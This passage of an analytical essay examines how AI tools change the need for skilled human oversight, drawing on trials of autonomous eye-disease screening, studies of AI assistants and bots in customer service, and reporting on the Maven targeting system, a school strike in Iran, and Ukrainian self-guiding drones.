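Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

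In 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The operators were existing staff who confirmed they had never photographed an eye. They had one four-hour training session on taking pictures, submitting them to the software and improving poor ones, and no further training.

The operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their quality within seconds, and the operator retakes any that are too poor. After three failures, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times. A second algorithm then looks for signs such as small hemorrhages and reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. Patients who have it should see a specialist, and the others should be screened again in a year.

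The trial produced complete results for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 87.2% of these people (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 similar patients, it would miss about 30 cases and refer about 70 people unnecessarily. It detected all 16 people with the most advanced form. Forty participants had no usable reference diagnosis, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

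### What counts as the right answer

These figures depend on the reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers treat as correct, which was demanding in this trial. Certified photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the images the software analyzed, and three experienced readers graded them by majority vote. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same flat photographs that the software analyzed. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity to the harder standard, the novices' poorer photographs and a less selective choice of patients. A buyer who compared one product's 97% with another's 87% without checking how each was measured could easily choose the worse product.

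Specialists also miss cases when researchers hold them to this kind of standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but the software may well be more reliable than an ordinary specialist examination.

AI has less of an advantage over experts who read photographs for a living. England's screening program requires its human graders to find more than 85% of the cases that need referral. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) compared a Google system in Thailand with retina specialists, who read the images with a sensitivity of 84.8%. When the software cleared a patient, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the specialists.

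General physicians are a much weaker baseline. Retinal Physician's *Updates in the Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Landscape* cites a 2022 study in which primary care providers examined the retina in only 12% of patients and detected none of the disease. Primary care clinics now use the software, and almost any working tool would improve on that record.

Accuracy varies widely between systems, so one system's results are a poor guide to another's. Researchers gave seven algorithms the same images from 23,724 American veterans, and sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Most of the algorithms did no better than human graders, as Retinal Physician reports. A 2025 test of eight systems on about 200,000 English screening visits was more encouraging. The systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed referral, and at least 95.8% of those with the most advanced disease. The program's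 first-line graders had found 96.4% of those advanced cases. But false-alarm rates among people with no visible disease ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. The best system would reduce the human graders' caseload by 77%, and the worst by only 26%. The English program widens every patient's pupils, which improves the photographs, so the test doesn't show what results a novice would get with the software.

### Patients who would otherwise go unexamined

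A specialist's accuracy doesn't help patients who never see the specialist. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye care provider, with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

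The 100% is unsurprising because these patients were already in the building. The practical benefit of a tool that ordinary staff can run is that it can be used where patients already are. A camera that sent its pictures to a specialist elsewhere would be just as convenient, but the trial didn't include that alternative.

It did suggest that people are more likely to seek follow-up care when they get their results immediately. The software found signs of disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues note that after remote screening, where results come later, the share can be as low as 5% to 30%.

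A retina specialist's review of the photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 were real cases and about 15 were false alarms. Such false alarms do fairly little harm, because they send people to an examination that many of them were due to have anyway. The trial is weaker evidence for wider use because the Food and Drug Administration had not cleared the system for people this young, and at least one author was affiliated with its maker.

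A larger trial in Tanzania, covering 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, supports the same conclusion, according to *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Of those who needed a specialist, 35.9% went to one within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, so most people in both groups still didn't go in that time.

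AI screening probably affects eyesight much less than it affects the number of examinations. Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026) estimate in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* that strategies using AI produce about three times as many screenings. But *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, another model, which the maker of IDx-DR has posted on its website, predicts that about 6% fewer patients would lose vision within five years with AI screening than with examinations by eye care providers (1,535 versus 1,625 per 100,000).

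### When the photographs are poor

Google's system had difficulties in Thai clinics that had little to do with how well it read good photographs. Nurses there already photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the software. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. In the later study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images. Poor lighting, unreliable internet connections and disrupted routines all caused problems.

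Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulties with IDx-DR when they screened 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital for *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. To imitate a busy clinic, they used no eye drops and allowed no retakes after the software had rejected a set of images. Only 63.4% of patients got a result. Among those who did, the software gave the same grade as an ophthalmologist 54.2% of the time, a more severe one 41.0% of the time and a milder one 4.8% of the time. It recognized 94.4% of severe cases.

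Taking the photographs also required skill. The software could not analyze 46.9% of the images a medical student took on the first day. That share fell to zero by the fourth day of practice, but rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. Four hours of training was enough in the American trial partly because the operators could retake pictures and use eye drops.

The software also fails more often with patients who are older or have severe disease. Small pupils and cataracts make the retina hard to photograph, so the people without a result were about 15 years older on average than those with one. In Hunfeld and colleagues' study, staff could not get a full set of images from 37% of the patients with severe disease in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. A clinic that did not refer patients without a result would therefore miss many of those in most danger.

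Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Boston, installed AI cameras in 20 clinics over three years, according to Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*. Staff have done just over 4,000 examinations, of which 72% gave a usable result, compared with 96.1% in the 2018 trial.

Whether these rates are good enough depends on what the software replaces. The table below estimates how many of every 100 people with the disease each arrangement would find. It assumes the software's sensitivity is always 87.2%, every patient comes to the clinic and sits for photographs, and nobody without a result sees a specialist.

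| Arrangement | Patients with a result | Sensitivity | Cases found per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect specialist, half of patients attend | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| Ophthalmologist at the best rate cited, half attend | 50% | 73% | about 37 |
| English program, graders at the minimum standard | 82.7% | 85% | 70 |
| Software, image success as in the 2018 trial | 96.1% | 87.2% | 84 |
| Software, as in Boston | 72% | 87.2% | 63 |
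| Software, as in the German hospital | 63.4% | 87.2% | 55 |

The software would find more cases than a specialist who makes no mistakes but whom half the patients never visit, even with the German hospital's poor photographs. It would find fewer than England's human graders, even with Boston's photographs, because the English program already reaches 82.7% of its patients. The case for the software is strongest where no such program exists, as in most of the United States.

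### Oversight without a skilled operator

The operator catches almost no wrong diagnoses, because a clinic worker with four hours' training can't tell a missed hemorrhage from a healthy retina. Experience might not help much either. Beede and colleagues found that the Thai nurses varied in their ability to assess photographs. The designers of IDx-DR avoided Bainbridge's objection to unskilled supervisors by not asking the operator to supervise.

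They did this partly through the approval trial. Because novices ran the system and nobody corrected its output, the 87.2% already reflects any reduction caused by their inexperience. Boeing, by contrast, relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. As *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains, the approval trial also tested whether accuracy differed by race, ethnicity or sex. It found no significant differences. Makers of later systems have run similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compares AEYE-DS with a panel of expert readers in three studies of more than 1,200 patients, though several of its authors work for the system's maker.

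The operator still corrects one kind of error, a bad photograph, and can do so without medical knowledge because of the quality check. About 65% of participants in the 2018 trial needed only one set of pictures, and about 24% needed eye drops. If the pictures remain too poor, the software gives no diagnosis, and the clinic needs a rule for what to do with the patient. Johns Hopkins refers people with inconclusive results to its eye institute, just as it does those with positive results, according to *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026).

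Specialists catch the false alarms, since they examine everyone with a positive result who turns up. Missed cases are much harder to notice. The patient goes home reassured, and the clinic finds out only if a later screening detects the disease or someone rereads the photographs. To check for missed cases, one plan that researchers evaluated for England would send human graders a random 10% of the cases the software had cleared. An American clinic that bought the software because it had no graders would have to pay outsiders to do this. Independent comparisons can help, but the study of American veterans did not name the seven products, so clinics could not use it to avoid the worst one.

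The software also checks for fewer conditions than a full eye examination does. In the 2018 trial, it did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. It was not designed to find either condition, but patients may not know that.

Liability gives the maker a further reason to keep errors down. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which the review calls exceptional. Unlike in Michigan, more of the cost of errors can therefore fall on the organization that can improve the software, if patients find out about them.

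### Slow uptake

Ease of use was not enough to make most American clinics adopt these systems quickly after 2018. Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, searched a national database of patient records from 2019 to 2023. AOP's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024) reports that only 4.2% of patients with diabetes had retinal imaging in those five years, and that AI screened 2.2% of those imaged, or fewer than one in 1,000 patients with diabetes. Shah and colleagues counted billing codes, so they would have missed unbilled examinations.

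Use has probably grown since then. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that figure doesn't measure how often they use it. The Boston clinics average about 200 examinations each, and each had at least 500 patients with diabetes when it joined.

Most of the obstacles to adoption are outside the operator's job. KFF Health News reports that Stanford took about a year to get the technology through its health system's cybersecurity and IT reviews, and that staff then had to learn to take pictures the software could read. In Boston, the team also had to confirm that specialists would accept the patients it referred. Steinzor and Armstrong (2026), in *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*, add that many of the tools are expensive and that understaffed clinics often lack the time to take the images. The clinics with the most to gain may therefore find the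 software hardest to adopt. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict this, since a short training course reduces only one of the demands a new technology makes on an organization.

Payment is a further problem. In 2021 Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans, set its national rate at $45.36 per examination, while the median rate private insurers negotiated was $127.81. At the Medicare rate, 200 examinations would earn a clinic about $9,000. The Boston clinics got their cameras through a grant.

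## Customer service: help for novices and replacement of staff

A customer-service agent with an AI assistant can read each suggestion before the customer does, so the agent is better able to judge the AI's output than a clinic worker who screens patients for eye disease and has no way to judge the software's answer. Some companies have gone further and let the AI talk to customers directly so that they need fewer agents. Customer service therefore allows a comparison, within one trade, between AI that helps less skilled workers and AI that replaces them.

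### Suggestions learned from the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and served small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

The assistant's maker had further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT on past chats, including those of agents the company rated as top performers. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, but gave no suggestion when it had too little data about a problem. Agents took a three-hour online course and could then use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

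The company could not train everyone at once, so agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who didn't have it yet. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, and the most skilled fifth gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. That is valuable in an industry where about 60% of agents leave each year.

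Managers decided which agents got the assistant and when, so the study was not a randomized experiment. However, a pilot in which the company picked 22 agents at random gave similar results.

With the assistant, the best agents solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. These agents still followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted them, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. Their weaker replies could eventually make the assistant worse too, because it learns from their chats.

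### When the system went down

The AI assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents still finished chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. This suggests that agents had not only been copying the AI's replies. The improvement was slight after one month of use and clear after three. It appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, which fits the idea that they learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

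This is limited evidence against simple deskilling, at least over a few months. Large outages were rare, and the estimates are noisy. Chat times also seemed to fall more during outages than when the assistant was working, which suggests that the outage chats were of a different kind. The outage data include chat length but not whether the agent solved the problem. The test also requires data on how an agent worked before getting the assistant, so it cannot show what newcomers learn if they have it from their first day.

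### Whether novices notice a bad suggestion

Agents at the software company followed about 38% of the suggestions, but their catch rate is unknown because nobody recorded which suggestions were wrong. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that comes closer to measuring it. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents, while 3,045 others worked without it. All the agents in both groups had less than a year's experience. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

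Ni and colleagues checked whether the AI's diagnosis matched the problem that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The weakest fifth of agents used the AI's suggestions in 40.4% of chats when the two matched and 37.0% when they did not, compared with 19.7% and 15.5% for the best fifth. A mismatch is only a rough sign of an AI error, because an agent misled by the AI might record its diagnosis. Agents could also edit a suggestion before sending it. Even so, the weakest agents used suggestions from mismatched diagnoses almost as often as those from matching ones, so they probably caught only a small share of the AI's errors. The best agents were not much more selective.

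The weakest agents nevertheless benefited most. Their customer ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while the best agents' ratings fell by 0.28. The 0.81-point rise is hard to take at face value. The weakest agents used suggestions in only 39% of their chats, so a rise that large implies that using them in every chat would raise ratings by more than two points. But the direction of the effect agrees with the results from the software company. A bad suggestion may do little damage in a chat, since the customer can reply that it is wrong.

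Better ratings didn't mean that agents solved more problems. Across all agents, the share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days did not change, and for the best agents it rose by about one percentage point. Ni and colleagues found that the best agents spent more time in other chats when they used the assistant, so they replied more slowly. They also point out that Alibaba's rules limited what any agent could offer a customer, however good the diagnosis.

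### Autor's case for extending expertise

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the economist David Autor uses the software company's results to support a much larger claim. He argues that computers made information cheap, which mainly helped the professionals who make decisions with it, while automating much of the clerical work that had supported the middle class. AI could reverse this by guiding less elite workers through decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. More people would then have well-paid work, and services such as health care would cost less.

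His precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped, but the change mainly required new training programs, a certification system and a long fight with the American Medical Association.

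Autor's argument depends on workers having "foundational training" and judgment. He imagines following an online video to replace the fuse box in his old house, only to find that his fuse box differs from the one in the video. Without an electrician's knowledge, he would risk a shock or a fire. An electrician could use the same video safely. For the same reason, he doesn't expect AI to let untrained people do high-stakes work in general.

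The evidence from customer service supports only part of this. The agents got better at their existing job but did not take over an expert's work. Autor also wrote when AI was, in his words, "not trustworthy with facts and numbers". Models have since become far better at both, so workers may need less of a foundation than he thought. He gives no way to measure how much foundation is enough, so an employer could decide that a few hours of training is sufficient.

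### When customers cannot easily leave

Autor presents his argument as a possibility, not a forecast. A company could use the same technology to provide worse service for less money, and its profit from doing so would depend largely on whether dissatisfied customers left.

Suppose a bot saves a company $2 per chat but annoys one more customer in every 20 than a human agent would, and each customer is worth $200 in future profit. If 30% of those annoyed customers leave, the company loses $3 per chat in future profit, which is more than the bot saves. If only 5% leave, because switching is a nuisance or competitors are no better, it loses 50 cents per chat and comes out $1.50 ahead, even though the customers are just as annoyed.

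Alibaba expanded an AI customer service system even though ratings fell in the chats it handled. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial from August 2024 in which the AI answered customers with standard problems, who accounted for less than 10% of chats. A human worker supervised and could take over, and monitoring software could also transfer the chat to the worker. These chats became 16.8% shorter and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended. It had some reason to do so, because supervisors paid more attention to their other chats, where ratings rose slightly, and the average rating across all chats hardly changed.

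The table compares the supervised chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Length | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | up 6 points | down 0.93 |
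| Supervisor took over first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | down 3 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | no clear change | down 0.86 |

Supervisors started about a fifth of the takeovers, and the monitoring software started the rest. The supervisors dealt well with technical problems but made less effort with frustrated customers, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Alibaba paid them per chat for these, without the quality bonus it paid on other chats, so they had little financial reason to step in early. The harm to frustrated customers may be smaller than the table shows, because many customers in the comparison chats would never have become frustrated.

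When the AI finished a chat alone, customers gave much lower ratings even though they were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the AI communicated. Today's models may well do better, but in 2024 Alibaba was willing to accept the lower ratings in exchange for shorter chats.

### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known example of a company that seemed to change its mind. It stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. In February 2024, Klarna announced that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). According to the press release, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of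 customer service chats in its first month*, customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and got an answer in under two minutes instead of 11. These figures cover a single month, and a bot that gets the easier questions will look faster than people even if it is no better.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that this could lead to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Klarna would now hire staff so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new staff would work remotely "in an Uber-type of setup" and that Klarna hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it still outsourced.

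Many headlines called this a reversal. Siemiatkowski replied that Klarna was giving AI more customer-service work, as OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports. He later said that AI would answer easy questions while human help became a "VIP experience", and that he still planned to reduce headcount in the long term. Customer Experience Dive adds that Klarna was recruiting some of the new agents from its own customers.

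By February 2026 Klarna had deleted the 2024 press release, according to CX Foundation (2026). Siemiatkowski now said that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the chatbot, because the company had outsourced less work and not replaced people who left. Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year through attrition, as Finextra reports. His statement doesn't cover agents at the outsourcing companies, who may have lost work. Klarna has therefore corrected its use of AI but not abandoned it, and its new agents mostly replace other people.

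### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia quickly reversed a plan to replace 45 customer service jobs with a voice bot on its inquiries line. In July 2025 it had told a union that it would cut 90 jobs, including those 45, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

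Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was weak support for cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls per person per working day, or one every 50 minutes. Unless the calls were very long, the bot had saved far less than 45 jobs' worth of work.

The Finance Sector Union took disputes with the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and asked members for evidence of rising workloads. In August the bank apologized and offered the workers the choice of staying, moving to another job or leaving. A bank spokesperson admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank had misjudged how much work the bot removed. Neither side's published case relied on how often the bot gave wrong answers.

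### How common reversals are

Bussewitz (2026), in an Associated Press article advising workers whose former employers want them back, writes that it is hard to know how often companies rehire workers they replaced with AI, but that it happens often enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang". According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), some studies have found that about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure includes regret as well as rehiring, and about two-thirds of the companies did neither.

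SHL, which sells employment tests and has an interest in employers valuing people's skills, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Nearly one in five of the Americans said that an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

That is difficult to reconcile with what employers report. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer-service leaders, and only 21% said they had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). If all their organizations were the same size, these cuts would amount to about 3.5% of the agents. Employers can hardly have replaced a fifth of all American workers with AI and then recalled them, so many of SHL's respondents probably meant something looser than losing a job.

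### What made companies change course

ITPro reports that AI had reduced Klarna's customer-support costs, so the reasons Siemiatkowski gave, quality and the brand, are more plausible than cost. Klarna should worry about annoying shoppers, because they can choose another way to pay at their next purchase. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and may have cared about its reputation with investors too.

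At Commonwealth Bank, the pressure came from employees, who knew how many calls they were getting and had a union and a tribunal that could make the bank respond. In the published accounts, customers played a much smaller part.

In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not worked as well as it expected. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, admitted the company had wrongly thought AI and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. Ford had a financial reason to correct this, since a carmaker eventually pays for many of its own mistakes through warranty repairs and recalls. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, bore little of the cost of its false fraud findings, and claimants could not switch to another agency.

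To go back to human staff, a company also needs people who can still do the work. Commonwealth Bank's workers had not yet left, and Klarna could recruit from its customers. Ford needed engineers with years of experience and had to look for some of them among its former employees. A company that waits until such people have retired may be unable to correct the mistake by hiring.

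## AI in targeting: the Maven system and self-guiding drones

The US military's Maven Smart System lets a small group of soldiers do targeting work that once took a very large staff. In tests reported in 2024, it recognized objects less accurately than human analysts did, so at that time it was a less reliable tool that reduced the need for skilled people. Ukraine's self-guiding attack drones steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight, which is the hardest part for a human pilot. Unlike Maven in those tests, they may do their task better than most of the people available to do it.

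### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), collects much of what the public knows about the software.

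Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources and shows it on one map. Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each. A user picks a target, and the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the weapons that could hit it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program, although the request still has to go through the chain of command. Palantir later added large language models, which summarize documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do next.

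The first job Maven takes over from analysts is reviewing imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

Maven also does a lot of clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Automating this work saves analysts time without replacing much of their expertise. Accuracy matters more in image recognition because it does replace some of that expertise.

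### Accuracy and staffing in 2024

Human analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and that Livingstone (2026) repeats in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow, possibly in part because its training data emphasized deserts.

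The 60% figure doesn't distinguish between missing a tank and mistaking a farmer's truck for one, although the second error could kill bystanders if nobody notices it.

The comparison with analysts also assumes that an analyst looks at every image. Suppose a unit's analysts have time for only 5% of its images. If they spot 84% of the tanks in those images, they would find about 4 of every 100 tanks on their own. If Maven instead searches every image and finds 60 of the 100, and the analysts confirm 84% of those, the unit would find about 50. Even if Maven found only 30, the unit would still find about 25. Maven is therefore far more useful than the comparison with analysts suggests, provided the analysts can keep up with its false alarms.

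The best-known staffing figure comes from Emelia Probasco, who also co-wrote the CSET study of Patriot and Aegis. Her *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and that many consider the most efficient in US military history.

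The comparison is between exercises and a real war. Probasco's team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, and watched one development exercise. Her paper doesn't define the measure of performance on which the two cells matched, or report how many wrong targets either chose. The general in charge judged progress by how efficient the targeting was, so the cells may have matched mainly in speed and volume.

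The 20 people also had help from at least 21 software and AI companies, and perhaps as many as 70, which updated the system in 90-day cycles. When changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. An ordinary unit with the same software but no engineers nearby might not have noticed, or might have had no one to report the problem to.

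Newer public figures mostly measure speed and scale. CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. An unnamed official credited image recognition with making targeting ten times faster and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS also writes that performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. That is very likely, since image recognition has advanced a great deal, so the 60% figure is probably out of date. But without a newer error rate, there is little support for CSIS's claim that Maven speeds up decisions while maintaining analytical rigor.

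Working faster can also reduce the share of the AI's errors that people catch. Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

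The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Public information about the causes comes from journalists, who mostly cite unnamed officials.

The newspapers reported that the intelligence was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the school building from a neighboring military base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The Washington Post, in a story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also reported that the target list probably contained an error.

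The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst spotted changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators reportedly found two central failures: others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems didn't share information.

Journalists disagree more about the part AI played. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, who say the compound was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades, whereas the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the target again in the day or two before the strike. They could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether they did. An internet search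 could also have found the school. On this account, human experts made the mistake and AI might have caught it.

Other accounts give AI a larger role. O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, in addition to old intelligence. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's description, unless "generate" includes pulling targets from existing lists.

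Both could be partly right. Maven may not have put the school on any list, but it helped the military work through its lists much faster. CSIS says 1,000 targets a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Suppose one target in 500 on an old list is wrong. At 100 strikes a day, the military would hit a wrong target every five days and might discover the problem before hitting a second. At 1,000 a day, it would hit two on the first day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. At the same error rate, about 26 of those strikes would have hit wrong targets. A slower system would have given reviewers more time for each target, although they might still have missed the school.

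Anthropic may be unable to say what part Claude played. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, an Anthropic official said the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. The company learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January 2026 raid on Venezuela.

The maker of the eye-disease software had to test it with novice operators before selling it. Nobody seems to have tested Claude this way with the officers who would use it for targeting, so the error rate of the model and its users together is unknown.

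Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was because failures going back years needed further investigation. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and an AI that copies existing practice can make such errors faster.

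### Drones that steer the last stretch

Pilots steer many of Ukraine's small attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera. The last few hundred meters are the hardest because the drone is low enough that hills and buildings can block its radio signal, and enemy jammers are often near the target.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the flight without a signal. The pilot flies close enough to see the target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then tracks that part of the picture and steers toward it. The pilot still finds and chooses the target, but no longer has to fly the final approach.

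Kateryna Bondar makes the most prominent claim about its effect in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), also published by CSIS. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that one or two drones can then do what used to take eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit needs almost seven drones per hit on average at a 15% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

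These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Units might give guided drones to their best crews or use them against easier targets. A hit may also leave a vehicle working. Companies that sell guidance modules benefit from high figures, and the Ukrainian government and its suppliers have reasons not to publicize failures.

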